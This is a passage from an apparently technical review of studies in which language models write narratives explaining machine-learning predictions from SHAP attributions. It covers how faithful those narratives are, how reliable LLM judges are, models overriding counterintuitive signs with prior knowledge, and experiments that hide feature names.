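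On the context-awareness scale, a narrative gets 1 point for comparing a value with the average, and 2 only if it also explains what may have caused the contribution. In the house example, "The 2003 construction date adds about $9,100" would score 0. Mentioning the average date would raise the score to 1, and adding that buyers tend to pay more for newer houses would raise it to 2. A developer who chose prompts by this score would select those that make the language model draw most freely on prior knowledge, and would need a separate way to check what it adds.

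### Style examples and their price

*Explingo* has the largest of the 2024 experiments. Zytek and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,197 narratives, one for each pairing of 169 explanations with 13 prompts. GPT-4o also scored the narratives as an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores texts in place of a human reader. The prompts differed mainly in how many sample narratives they contained. People wrote some of the samples, and software generated others, keeping only those that got near-perfect grades from the same judge. Each score below runs from 0 to 4.

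| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

The judge marks each narrative as either accurate or inaccurate, so 3.29 means that about 82% passed. All of the narratives written without samples passed. In this system, "fluency" means how closely a narrative matches the style of the hand-written samples, so a language model that had never seen them was bound to score badly on it.

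For the same reason, the experiment reveals little about how well the narratives suit their audience. One prompt without samples told GPT-4o that its readers had no experience with machine learning and asked it to sound as natural as possible. Fluency stayed at 2.47, and accuracy slipped to 3.91. Such readers might well have preferred those narratives, but the fluency score measured only resemblance to a handful of samples, so it could not reflect that preference.

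Zytek and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell when samples were added because a longer prompt gives the language model more chances to hallucinate, and because some samples may themselves be inaccurate. Their results for individual styles suggest that one set of samples may also have contributed much of the drop. Accuracy was above 3.7 in six of the nine sets, each of which had its own style, but zero in PDF 2, a set about malicious PDF files. If PDF 2 also scored zero in the condition with one hand-written sample, it alone would account for about 0.44 of the 0.71 points lost there.

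The researchers attribute PDF 2's lower accuracy score to the missing averages, which the judge would have needed to check words like "larger", but this can't fully explain it. Samples in another PDF set also mention "a larger metadata size", and that set's narratives scored a perfect 4.00 for accuracy. A set about houses describes living spaces as "relatively smaller" and scored 3.73. One possible difference is that a PDF 2 sample calls a total size of 7 KB "large", although that is small for a PDF. Without a reference value in the prompt, the judge may have relied on its prior knowledge of typical PDF sizes. Rerunning the experiment with the averages supplied would have settled the question and isolated the effect of a single piece of context. The researchers left this for future work.

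The results for generated samples are harder to interpret. The last row of the table shows an average accuracy of 3.80, but the paper's figures by style show a zero for PDF 2 in the two highest-scoring settings, including this one. Even if the other eight styles had perfect scores, the average would be only 3.56. Unless the nine styles are weighted very unequally, the 3.80 must leave something out, and that omission could explain the apparent advantage of generated samples.

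A language model can imitate a style well and still be inaccurate. Given three hand-written samples, the smaller model Mistral 7B scored 3.91 for fluency, higher than GPT-4o with the same number of samples, but only 0.98 for accuracy. It imitated the samples almost perfectly, but about three-quarters of its narratives were wrong.

### Replacing measurements with words

When a prompt includes an average, the language model can decide whether a value is high. Software can also make that decision beforehand and give the model only the result. *Reading the Mask* (Sharma, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for breast tumours on MRI scans. The study has no prediction to explain and no attributions, but the language model has much the same job of turning a table into accurate prose.

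Their software compares eight measurements of each tumour with reference values and converts them into terms from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reports on breast images. For example, it divides the increase in brightness soon after contrast dye is injected by the increase at the end of the scan. A result above 1.1 becomes "washout", one below 0.9 becomes "persistent", and anything between becomes "plateau". The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, receives the terms and ten sample texts, but not the numbers.

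The scoring program counted 21,080 of 21,084 entries as correctly reported. The other four were false alarms caused by one sentence, used for four tumours, which stated that "fast" enhancement was *not* seen and that it was medium instead. The program searches for BI-RADS terms in order and does not account for the word "not". The researchers also changed one table entry at a time, kept the rest fixed, and had the language model write the text again. All 575 changes appeared in the new texts, which is good evidence that the prose depends on the table's contents.

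They then altered the prompt and generated texts for 150 tables under each condition:

| What the language model received | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| BI-RADS terms with sample texts (all 3,012 texts) | 0.9998 |
| BI-RADS terms without sample texts | 0.728 |
| Raw measurements | 0.066 |
| BI-RADS terms shuffled at random | 1.000 |

The drop from nearly 1 to 0.066 is weaker evidence for words over numbers than it looks, because at least two other things changed. The raw measurements went to a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B, about a tenth the size of Llama 3.3 70B. Mistral 7B, which is about as small, did badly in *Explingo* even with an easy table, so size alone could explain part of the drop.

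The scoring also put the raw condition at a disadvantage. The program counts an entry as correct only when it finds the right BI-RADS term, so a text that accurately reported a ratio of 1.3 would get no credit for it. Most of the failures were omissions. To do better, the language model would have had to classify the tumour itself. Some of the cut-offs are the points that divide this group of patients into thirds, so a language model could not apply them unless the prompt included them. The raw condition also produced real faults, as the language model began offering diagnoses although its instructions ruled them out. Having software choose the words is probably sensible and takes very little effort, but 0.066 does not measure how much it helps.

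Removing the sample texts lowered the score here, while adding them lowered accuracy in *Explingo*. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two scores treat omissions differently. Here, omissions account for 0.270 of the 0.272 lost without samples, so the language model was leaving entries out, or wording them in a way the program did not recognize, rather than getting them wrong. With samples, it learned which entries to mention and how to word them. In *Explingo*, the judge did not penalize omissions when scoring accuracy, and some samples encouraged words like "large" that the judge could not check. The language model picks up vocabulary from the samples, and whether this helps depends on whether the prompt contains the facts to support it.

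In the last row of the table, the terms were shuffled, so the descriptions of the tumours were medically meaningless, but the texts still reported them perfectly. A credit narrative would have reported the reversed code for home ownership just as faithfully. Sharma and colleagues found a more realistic version of the problem when they compared tables based on expert outlines of the tumours with tables based on automatic outlines. The two agreed on 77% of the terms overall, but on only 55% where a specialist had graded the automatic outline as missing the tumour. Matching each patient with another patient at random gave 42% agreement. Texts based on bad outlines were as faithful to their tables as the rest.

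### High scores without any attributions

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can explain forecasts from context without any attributions. They generated 660 explanations of forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, varying the forecasting model, the language model and the style of prompting. The prompts contained SHAP values, scores from LIME (another attribution method, which fits a simple model around a single case), or no attributions. Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5.

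| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant, and it was small. This is weak evidence that attributions hardly matter, because the prompt without them still described the household data and gave the forecast, the forecasting model's usual error, and the value of every feature, including consumption in each of the past seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays.

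For one week in November, one model forecast that a household would use 175 kilowatt-hours (kWh), after it had used 185 kWh the week before. Any recent language model can write a sensible paragraph about steady habits and the heating season from these figures, and much of it may be true of household electricity in general. But it can't know from them how the forecasting model used the week number. In a sample prompt for mid-October, the week number has a SHAP value of −8.12, so it lowered the forecast by about 8 kWh, and the generated text suggests that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling. Without the SHAP value, a language model could just as easily have written that colder weather raised the forecast. Both explanations sound plausible, and only the SHAP value shows whether the week number raised or lowered the forecast.

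The instructions gave the judges little reason to mark down such guesses. For accuracy, the judges were to assess only the information in the prompt: "Do not penalize explanations for missing information if none was provided". An explanation written without attributions therefore could not lose points for misreporting them. For helpfulness, the judges assessed whether a reader could tell how close the forecast was likely to be, which depends on the usual error, and every prompt included that figure. For relevance to lay users, they took the role of someone without technical knowledge who wants to know why the system made the forecast. Such a reader cannot tell a measured reason from a guessed one, just as most people found GPT-4's guesses about the misclassified lighthouse convincing.

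The scores are good evidence that context alone can produce clear and sensible prose, but very weak evidence about whether the reasons given are the forecasting model's reasons. A fairer test would compare the texts written without attributions with the SHAP values the language model never saw, and count how often it correctly guessed whether each feature raised or lowered the forecast.

The effect of adding SHAP values to the prompt also differed between language models, which the averages don't show. Relevance to experts rose from 3.79 to 4.13 for GPT-4o's explanations and from 4.33 to 4.51 for DeepSeek-R1's, but hardly improved for those of the much smaller Llama 3 8B. For lay users, relevance rose from 4.61 to 4.84 with DeepSeek-R1 but fell from 4.15 to 4.01 with Llama 3, which helps explain why the average did not change. Stronger language models seem to benefit more from attributions,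 so supplying them may well have become more useful since the study.

More context did not always go with higher scores. SARIMAX, one of the four forecasting models, is a classical statistical model without attributions, so the researchers added its full technical summary to the prompt, including coefficients, standard errors and diagnostics. Its explanations averaged 4.10, the lowest of the four models when none had attributions; the best averaged 4.39. Lukassen and colleagues find this paradoxical, because people regard SARIMAX as easier to interpret than the others. A simpler possibility is that a page of coefficients is poor material for a text of at most 200 words for a lay reader. The experiment can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the model, because only SARIMAX's prompts included one.

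Sample explanations lowered accuracy here too, from 4.70 to 4.33, but raised helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.53. The samples dealt with other subjects, such as sales at a supermarket chain in Madrid, so the drop in accuracy was not simply due to bad household examples. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell further, from 4.71 to 4.13. Together with *Explingo*, these results make a reasonable case that samples can lower accuracy, though LLM judges did the scoring in both studies.

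### How far to trust the judges

LLM judges are cheap and can score thousands of texts, but their reliability depends on what they are asked to judge. *SimXAI* (2026), which evaluates conversations about predictions, compared an LLM judge with human annotators. The two agreed around 90% of the time on whether a response was faithful to the explanation software's output. Agreement on whether a question depended on earlier parts of the conversation was also around 90% for a system that classifies text sentiment, but only 76.6% for one that predicts heart rates. A judge validated in one field may therefore do worse in another.

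Validation figures can also overstate a judge's reliability. The *Explingo* judge agreed with human labels of accuracy on 48 of 50 test narratives, but Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on those same 50 until agreement was high enough. It then rejected correct narratives in one set about mushrooms. In one case, the table showed that the lack of an odour and the broad gills both raised the predicted risk of poison, and the narrative reported this correctly, but the judge scored it 0. The researchers speculate that GPT-4o graded more cautiously because the subject was dangerous. It may also have been assessing whether the pattern itself was true, in which case it was grading the prediction model instead of the narrative. The average accuracy score for that set was 1.76 out of 4, and a developer who relied on it would have tried to fix prompts that already worked.

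*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists other known biases of LLM judges, which tend to favour longer texts, texts in certain positions, and texts by language models of their own family. Lukassen and colleagues limited the length and averaged two judges to reduce these effects. But DeepSeek-R1 was both a judge and one of the three writers, and it scored highest, with 4.66 against 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama 3. The other judge, GPT-4, is from the same family as GPT-4o. Averaging would halve any favouritism by one judge but not remove it. The differences between language models are probably too large to be only favouritism, but a slightly biased judge could easily create or conceal the difference of 0.04 between prompts with and without attributions.

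Agreement with human ratings doesn't solve the problem when the human raters can't see the relevant facts either. In *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated the output of SHAP, LIME and other explanation methods, and its ratings correlated fairly strongly with human ones (0.69). One quality it rated was faithfulness to the prediction model, but its prompt contained only a task description, the prediction, some feature values and the explanation. Nobody could tell from these whether the explanation matched how the prediction model worked. At best, such a rating measures how faithful an explanation *looks*, which is close to plausibility.

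Comparing extracted claims with the table is therefore the safer method for narratives, because anyone can look up the fact behind each verdict. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses value, sign and rank, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed two years earlier, and adds a measure of sentiment. Two narratives can be equally faithful and complete while one sounds encouraging and the other discouraging, which matters if tone varies with the applicant's social group. The study also records mentions of protected attributes. Its prediction models never used these personal characteristics, so any mention must have come from the language model and not from the SHAP values.

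Added reasons remain the hardest part to score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* successive pieces of a sentence, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

"Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 added reasons from narratives by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But when they gave language models tables with reversed attributions, which call for strange reasons, perplexity did not rise consistently, and for some models it fell. A language model that has to justify an odd claim writes a smoother reason than "exercise is unhealthy", one that is no more surprising than a good reason.

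## False attributions: when prior knowledge overrides the scores

When readable names and descriptions let a language model recognize the subject of a prediction, it can write what is usually true of that subject instead of what the scores show. Suppose a model that predicts exam results has learned to predict higher results for students with past failures. Past failures then have a positive score in the table, and a faithful narrative has to report it. A language model may instead write that the failures lowered the prediction, and few readers would question this because they expected it.

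Ordinary tables are a poor test for this error. Most attributions agree with common sense, so a language model that guessed every sign from the feature names would get many of them right. Good guesses could therefore explain part of the high sign agreement that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured with their long prompt. A better test would use tables in which the obvious guess is wrong.

### Reversing the scores

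Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues made such tables from the four features with the largest SHAP values. They reassigned the sizes of the four scores in reverse order, so that the least important of the four features had the largest score, and gave each feature the opposite of its true sign. Each feature kept its name, value, average and description. In the example below, the scores for goals and attempts come from the researchers' football data, and the other two are invented.

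| Place | True table | Reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals, +0.134 | Possession, −0.134 |
| 2 | Attempts, −0.051 | Fouls, +0.051 |
| 3 | Fouls, −0.040 | Attempts, +0.040 |
| 4 | Possession, +0.030 | Goals, −0.030 |

The team still scored 2 goals, compared with an average of 1.3, but according to the reversed table these goals slightly lowered its chance of an award.

The same four language models each explained 60 reversed tables, in four separate runs. The researchers then compared the narratives with the true tables, which the language models never saw. A narrative that faithfully reported its input would get every sign wrong and score zero. The researchers expected a score of about 4%, because the language models make occasional errors.

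| Language model | Wrong signs with true tables | Signs "corrected" with reversed tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

GPT-4o departed from its input about twenty times as often as usual, changing an average of slightly more than one sign per four-feature narrative. The changes matched the true table, but the model had no information that could confirm this. Changing signs in the same way when the table is genuine would make the narrative false.

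The language models did not restore the rest of the true table, and their rank agreement with it stayed between 1% and 6%. This is understandable, since almost anyone knows that goals help a team, but whether possession matters more than fouls is much less obvious. The narratives gave 98% to 99% of the feature values correctly, so the language models were still reading the table. Between 69% and 85% of the signs followed the reversed input, even though much of it was absurd.

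Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that a language model asked to explain an unreasonable table drifts from the task and writes something more plausible. They compare this with a known problem in question answering, where language models rely on what they learned in training over a document that contradicts it. Their prompt may have made the problem worse by asking why each feature mattered, because it is hard to think of a reason why scoring goals would hurt. They did not test the reversed tables without that request.

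The test also lacks a more important control, a version with the feature names hidden and the descriptions removed. If prior knowledge causes the corrections, a language model that sees only "feature A" and "feature B" should make no more errors than usual. Hiding the names here would identify the cause, though it could also be a remedy.

There are at least two other possible causes. The first is the predicted probability, which is also in the prompt. The researchers do not list it among the things they changed. If it stayed the same, the prompt would contain a prediction in favour of an award and a table of reasons against one, and a language model might change some signs to make its explanation consistent, even with the names hidden. The second is the extraction step. GPT-4o read the narratives and recorded the signs, with the feature descriptions in its own prompt, so it may sometimes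 have recorded the direction it expected instead of the one in the text. Its earlier test with scrambled tables was too easy to reveal this. A person could have checked for such errors by reading a few dozen of the narratives.

### Which signs changed

The researchers pooled 320 narratives about the student data, one for each combination of 20 students, four language models and four runs, to see which features the models "corrected". The number of past class failures was flipped most often. This fits the explanation from prior knowledge, since a positive effect of past failures is harder to explain than most of the other reversed effects. But the published results are counts, so a feature that appeared in more tables had more chances to be flipped.

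The corrections also went in the intuitive direction. For example, the narratives again described going out often as a disadvantage. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the sign of a SHAP value depends strongly on whether the feature is above or below its average. A student with more failures than average will usually have a negative score for failures in the true table and a positive one in the reversed table, so any change of sign can only make it negative again. The design therefore largely fixed the direction of the corrections, and only their frequency is informative.

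The rates also differed between datasets, ranging from 21% to 40% for credit and from 14% to 38% for students, depending on the language model. The paper repeats the student figures where the football figures should be, but the overall averages imply that football had a lower rate than credit for all four language models, and a rate below 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower football rates fit slightly awkwardly with the explanation from prior knowledge, because the researchers' own example of a nonsensical claim is that scoring five goals hurts a team. A likely reason for them is that most match statistics, unlike goals, have no obvious effect on an award, so the language models have less to correct.

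### Genuine scores that look wrong

A reversed table is an artificial test, but the same error occurs with real ones. He and Martens had DeepSeek-V3-0324 explain 100 predictions from unaltered tables, and deliberately kept the worst of four sets as a starting point for their feedback system. Of the 400 signs in these narratives, 17 were wrong, seven of them in the 20 student narratives. They then sorted the unfaithful narratives, both in this set and after revision, by their main cause:

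| Cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Confusing instruction | The feedback did not make clear what to change |
| Extraction mistake | The checker reported an error in an arguably correct narrative |
| Counterintuitive influence | The language model followed common sense instead of the table |
| Misleading coherence advice | Advice on style contradicted the table |
| Generation error | No cause could be found |

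Their example of a counterintuitive influence is a student without family support. The SHAP value for this feature was positive, so the lack of support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage.

The score has a plausible explanation. Families may well give the most help to children who are already struggling, in which case students without such help would do better on average. As with the bug reports that predicted renewal, the attribution would then correctly describe the model's pattern, even though one would expect help to improve students' results.

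Newer language models can make the same error. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's narrative for one student still followed common sense after revision, even though the feedback stated the correct direction. When He and Martens allowed up to ten rounds of feedback, no errors of this kind remained for any of their five language models. But they did not repeat the test with reversed tables, so their results cannot show whether newer models override the scores less often than the 2024 models did.

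The 3,632-euro loan that Cedro and Martens use as an example provides another case. The prediction was good credit risk, but positive scores favour *bad* risk:

| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Amount: 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Age: 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing: rents | −0.04 |
| Duration: 24 months | −0.03 |
| Sex: female | −0.03 |

The prediction model counted youth and renting in the applicant's favour, the opposite of what most people would expect. GPT-4.1 was prompted in several ways to explain the decision. With the *Explingo* prompt, without its samples, it wrote that all five features made the applicant look like a bad risk, although the model had predicted a good one. With extra rules for storytelling, it reported the effect of age correctly but still wrote that renting and the length of the loan increased the risk. In two other explanations, it treated the applicant's youth as a possible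 concern that other factors had outweighed.

In the first text, GPT-4.1 read both the positive score for the amount and the negative score for age as signs of bad risk. The prompts may not have made clear which outcome a positive score favours, but that could explain only a text in which every direction is reversed, and no single reading of the signs gives both of these results. The familiar idea that large loans to young tenants are risky would produce them. This is only one applicant, and Cedro and Martens, who printed the texts to compare their style, do not comment on the contradiction.

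### A reviewer without the table

In two of their five designs, He and Martens added a second language model, the "Coherence Agent", to suggest changes that would make the narrative flow better. It received the narrative but not the SHAP table, so it could use only the text and its prior knowledge to judge whether a statement made sense. They warn that it may suggest reversing the direction of a feature's effect to fit common sense. In the milder example they print, the agent suggested moving an unfavourable factor in a credit narrative after all the favourable ones, which would read more smoothly but break the order of importance.

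With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 28 of the 100 final narratives were unfaithful when the reviewer took part, compared with 9 in the same design without it. Most of the added errors were in the order, with rank agreement at 0.86 instead of 0.96. Sign agreement was 0.98 instead of 0.99, so these figures are only weak evidence that the reviewer pushed directions towards common sense. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the reviewer, because every narrative went through all the rounds with it, whereas without it the system stopped revising a narrative as soon as the check found no errors. The extra rewriting may have introduced errors into some correct narratives.

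### What the feedback loop can check

The simplest design is a feedback loop with no such reviewer. A language model extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature from the narrative, and a short program compares them with the table. The feedback lists the errors but not the corrections, so the model writing the narrative has to find those in the table, which is still in its prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the loop cut the number of unfaithful narratives from 30 of 100 to 3 and raised sign agreement from 0.958 to 1.000.

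The comparison program has no prior knowledge to bias it, so it flags a wrong sign for family support just as it would for a feature called `x12`. The extraction step is less reliable because it depends on a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the narratives and extracted the claims, and any error it missed would count as a success. He and Martens checked false alarms by hand but did not study missed errors, partly because the earlier test with scrambled tables had found none.

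They also had five language models extract the claims independently and took a majority vote, which left only one unfaithful narrative. Voting makes the result less likely to depend on one model's misreading, but in 4 of the 18 cases where the vote was wrong, all five models had misread the text, usually because its wording about importance was vague.

The loop has no way to check added reasons. The extraction prompt does ask for them, as general statements that someone "could" check later, but the program ignores them because the table has no column of reasons to compare them with. Here is an invented example:

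> First draft: Lack of family support lowers the prediction, because students without help at home tend to fall behind.
>
> Revised: Lack of family support raises the prediction, perhaps because students who manage alone become more independent.

The program would reject the first sentence and accept the second, because it can check the sign but not the reason. The sign is now right and no longer affected by prior knowledge, but the reason still comes from prior knowledge. The new reason has no more support than the old one, and it is wrong if the real explanation is that struggling students get more help.

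Something similar happened in one of the real student narratives. Perfect attendance had counted slightly against the student, and the draft suggested that it "may signal other unmeasured factors". To make the sentence clearer, the Coherence Agent proposed "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". This turned a guess into a claim about the prediction model, which cannot have learned anything about factors nobody measured. The program would not have flagged the new sentence, because the direction was correct.

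### Why perplexity does not help

Perplexity failed as a test of added reasons when the tables were reversed. With true tables, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured an average perplexity between about 74 and 103. With reversed tables, it fell by 4 to 18 points for Llama 3 and Mistral Large, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed anything from a drop of 7 to a rise of 14. Even with true tables, Mistral Large had slightly lower perplexity than the human writers, which by this measure would make its reasons better than theirs. In a pilot, He and Martens tried the measure again, found only negligible differences between drafts and revised narratives, and dropped it.

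A more basic problem is that perplexity measures surprise, and so also tests agreement with prior knowledge. "Students without family support tend to fall behind" is less surprising than "Students without family support tend to do better." A system that selected for low perplexity would therefore choose the first sentence even when the scores in the table supported the second.

Scores for a whole text have related faults. Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately empty explanation, full of phrases like "the result is the outcome", and its perplexity was 17.4, compared with 15.1 for a proper narrative. A repetitive list of features scored 4.7, which counts as the best of the three because lower perplexity is better. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also measured how similar the generated narratives were to human-written ones for the same cases, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Reversing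 the tables lowered this similarity by at most 0.011, from about 0.92, because the texts still mentioned the same features and values. A developer who relied only on this score would hardly notice that the explanations had become false.

### Causal wording

Some prompts ask for more than a reason. Cedro and Martens propose four rules for narratives, one of which is that a narrative should "explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction. To measure this, they count 19 phrases such as "as a result" and "due to", and compute

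causal score = *r* / *C*²

where *C* is the share of causal phrases among all the words, and a smaller *r* means that the text becomes predictable more quickly as it goes on. Lower scores are better, so doubling the share of causal phrases cuts the score to a quarter. A text without any such phrase has no score at all, because the formula would divide by zero, and it ranks last.

A SHAP table supports limited causal statements about the prediction model, such as "the loan amount pushed the prediction towards bad risk". It contains no mechanisms, so a language model can get a statement about borrowers such as "because large loans are harder to repay" only from prior knowledge. The phrase count cannot distinguish the two kinds of statement. It would presumably also favour the deliberately empty explanation, which includes "therefore", "because", "as a result" and "consequently" in six short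 sentences.

Cedro and Martens make a reasonable case that connected prose is easier to follow than a list, and their rule refers to why the *system* made its prediction. In practice, the narratives easily shift from explaining the system to making claims about the world. When GPT-4.1 explained the 22-year-old's loan under these rules, it ended one text with "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". The table contains nothing about responsibility, and the sentence could make a loan officer think the prediction model had assessed the applicant's character.

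It is unclear how much the rules themselves contribute to this. The causal scores did not differ significantly between any two methods, and the rules changed little when the original prompt already asked for a story. None of the seven measures Cedro and Martens propose compares the text with the attributions, so a narrative could improve on all of them while becoming less faithful.

### Attributions mistaken for measurements

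In the examples so far, prior knowledge changed a sign or supplied a reason, but it can also change what a language model takes the numbers to represent. In *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, Pourghasem (2025) had Llama 3 70B explain predictions made from smartphone sensor data. The prediction model used 128 moments of data to classify a person's activity, such as walking or standing, and each sensor signal had an attribution at every moment.

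Pourghasem revised the prompt in steps:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the explanations |
|---|---|
| All but the smallest attributions | Sometimes missed important moments or invented others |
| Only the influential moments | Mostly faithful and complete |
| Added: where the sensors were and what they measured | More interesting, but sometimes treated attributions as sensor readings |
| Added: an instruction not to infer readings or movements | The error disappeared |
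| Added: the actual sensor values | Generic and repetitive, with less attention to the attributions |

In one case, Llama wrote that the classifier had predicted standing because of "strong upward acceleration" at the start. The high number at that moment was an attribution score, which showed that the acceleration signal had influenced the prediction, not that the acceleration was strong or upward. Llama had little basis for such an explanation until the prompt described the sensors. It then interpreted the scores as descriptions of a person's movement.

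The third step is one of the few cases in which a researcher added background information and changed nothing else. It is good evidence that context can introduce a new kind of error and that one sentence of instruction can remove it. It is weak evidence of how often the error occurs, because Pourghasem judged the texts by reading them and does not report counts. The last step is a useful warning, because giving the language model the real measurements, an obvious remedy for inventing them, made the explanations worse.

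A model can invent explanations even when it doesn't recognize the subject. Pourghasem also used artificial data with numbered features that had no real-world meaning. When all the attributions in a case were close to zero, Llama still tended to name some moments as influential, even when the prompt stated the threshold for importance. These explanations averaged only 2.6 out of 5 for faithfulness. Hiding the feature names would not have helped, since they already had no meaning, but removing the unimportant numbers from the prompt raised the average to 5.

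Readers are unlikely to catch such errors. In a survey of 12 people, the nine without expertise in explainable AI rated Llama's explanations as more faithful than template-based ones, even though the template copied the attributions directly and so could not misreport them. Pourghasem suspects that readers judged the template explanations less faithful because they were less clear.

### What a corrected narrative can hide

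An odd attribution may be the only visible evidence that a prediction model is faulty, and a narrative that "corrects" the sign to fit common sense removes that evidence. The correction can therefore do harm even when it tells the reader something true, such as that students with past failures tend to do worse.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, give the example of an index column that drives a model's predictions. If someone sorted the training data by outcome before numbering the rows, the row number would reveal the outcome, and the model would look excellent until it was used on new cases. A large attribution for "record number" would expose the fault at once. But a language model asked to explain that attribution might suggest that long-standing customers are more loyal, which would make the fault look like a real pattern.

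The reversed housing codes are another case. The odd statement that renting raised an applicant's chance of repayment gives an attentive reader a reason to check the codes. If the language model "corrects" the statement, the narrative becomes wrong about the attribution as well as the applicant, and the reader no longer has that reason to check.

The reversed tables can represent a badly broken prediction model that had learned that failing classes helps and scoring goals hurts. For between 15% and 31% of the features, its users would have read that it worked as they expected. Most of the absurd statements would still have appeared, so anyone who read a few narratives would probably have become suspicious. The fault would be much easier to miss in a model with only one odd feature, particularly one like past failures.

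Karolczak and Stefanowski go further and caution against using language models to write narratives for tabular predictions at all, because the narratives can give plausible reasons that have no basis in the prediction model, and readers may trust them because they are fluent. Much of this criticism concerns how language models handle raw data, so it applies less to narratives written from attributions, where a program can check that the signs are reported correctly. It still applies fully to any reasons the language model adds.

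The reply has limits, because many odd attributions are not faults, as the student without family support shows, and a reader who treats each one as a sign of a fault will waste a lot of time. Readers may also miss real faults. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite an experiment in which people who could see how much weight a model gave each feature were worse at detecting its errors than people who could not. A faithful narrative therefore gives readers only a chance to spot the problem, but a corrected one removes even that chance. The people most likely to spot the problem, such as developers and experienced caseworkers, are also those whose doubts matter most.

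A narrative can keep an odd score and still read well if it describes the score as odd. The Coherence Agent sometimes did this, although it also caused problems. For a 29-year-old patient whose below-average age had slightly raised the predicted risk of diabetes, the agent kept the direction of the effect and proposed adding the word "paradoxically".

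## Experiments that hide or change feature names

The tests with reversed tables had no control in which the language model could not see the feature names. Researchers have run experiments that hide or change names, but mostly on other tasks, in which a language model predicts outcomes or ranks candidates from raw data. Names matter more for making predictions than for putting finished attributions into words. The number 27 is of little use without knowing that it is an age, but a score of +0.08 beside "feature B" already shows that the feature raised the prediction. These experiments therefore can't show how often a narrative will be wrong, but they are better evidence of what a language model infers from a name and of how to test this fairly.

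### Wrong names and missing names

TabLLM writes out each row of a table as a list of feature names and values, and a language model predicts the outcome from that list. Its developers tested the effect of the names by leaving them out and by shuffling them among the columns, so that a loan amount might be labelled as an age. Sheem, Lee and colleagues reanalysed the results in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). They measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

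On Credit-g, a copy of the German credit data, the original names beat the shuffled ones by 0.09. That looks like evidence that names help, but the original names also scored 0.13 *below* a prompt with values only. The gap has two parts:

original − shuffled = (original − values only) + (values only − shuffled)

0.09 = −0.13 + 0.22

The language model did 0.22 worse with shuffled feature names than with no names, so it evidently used the names. This does not show that correct names helped it.

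The values-only prompt isn't a fair comparison either. Removing the names also removed the list layout around them, and the change of layout may have affected the score. Sheem and colleagues therefore replaced each name with a neutral identifier such as `feature_001` and kept the layout, order and values. They reran the experiment with TabLLM's original language model, the 11-billion-parameter T0, without giving it any solved cases from the datasets. These are some of the differences in AUROC:

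| Dataset | Original minus shuffled names | Original minus neutral identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 |
| Jungle | +0.230 | +0.025 |
| Car | +0.409 | +0.300 |
| Average of all nine | +0.112 | +0.088 |

On Credit-g, the true names made practically no difference, possibly in part because of the wrong value labels in this dataset. On Jungle, about nine-tenths of the gap between original and shuffled names was damage from the shuffling, so comparing the two would greatly overstate how much the names helped. On Bank, the names helped, but a test against shuffled names would have missed it. On average, names helped T0 predict.

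The choice of neutral identifiers can affect the results. Sheem and colleagues assigned the same identifiers to the columns in 24 ways, and the average benefit of real names ranged from 0.088 to 0.124. For four of the nine datasets, the estimated benefit was positive with some assignments and negative with others, though the change of sign was clearly more than noise only for Jungle. With labels such as "Field A", the average benefit was slightly smaller, at 0.072. Any test of neutral identifiers should therefore use several sets of them.

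The benefit also shrank as the language model was trained on more solved cases, from 0.088 with none to 0.035 with 32 and 0.007 with 512. Names are valuable when they are the only clue to how a feature relates to the outcome, and much less so when the data show it. An attribution table gives the direction and size of each effect, so a language model writing a narrative should need names only to make the text readable. The analogy between solved cases and a table is imperfect, because training changes the language model itself, whereas a table is only part of the prompt and prior knowledge can still override it.

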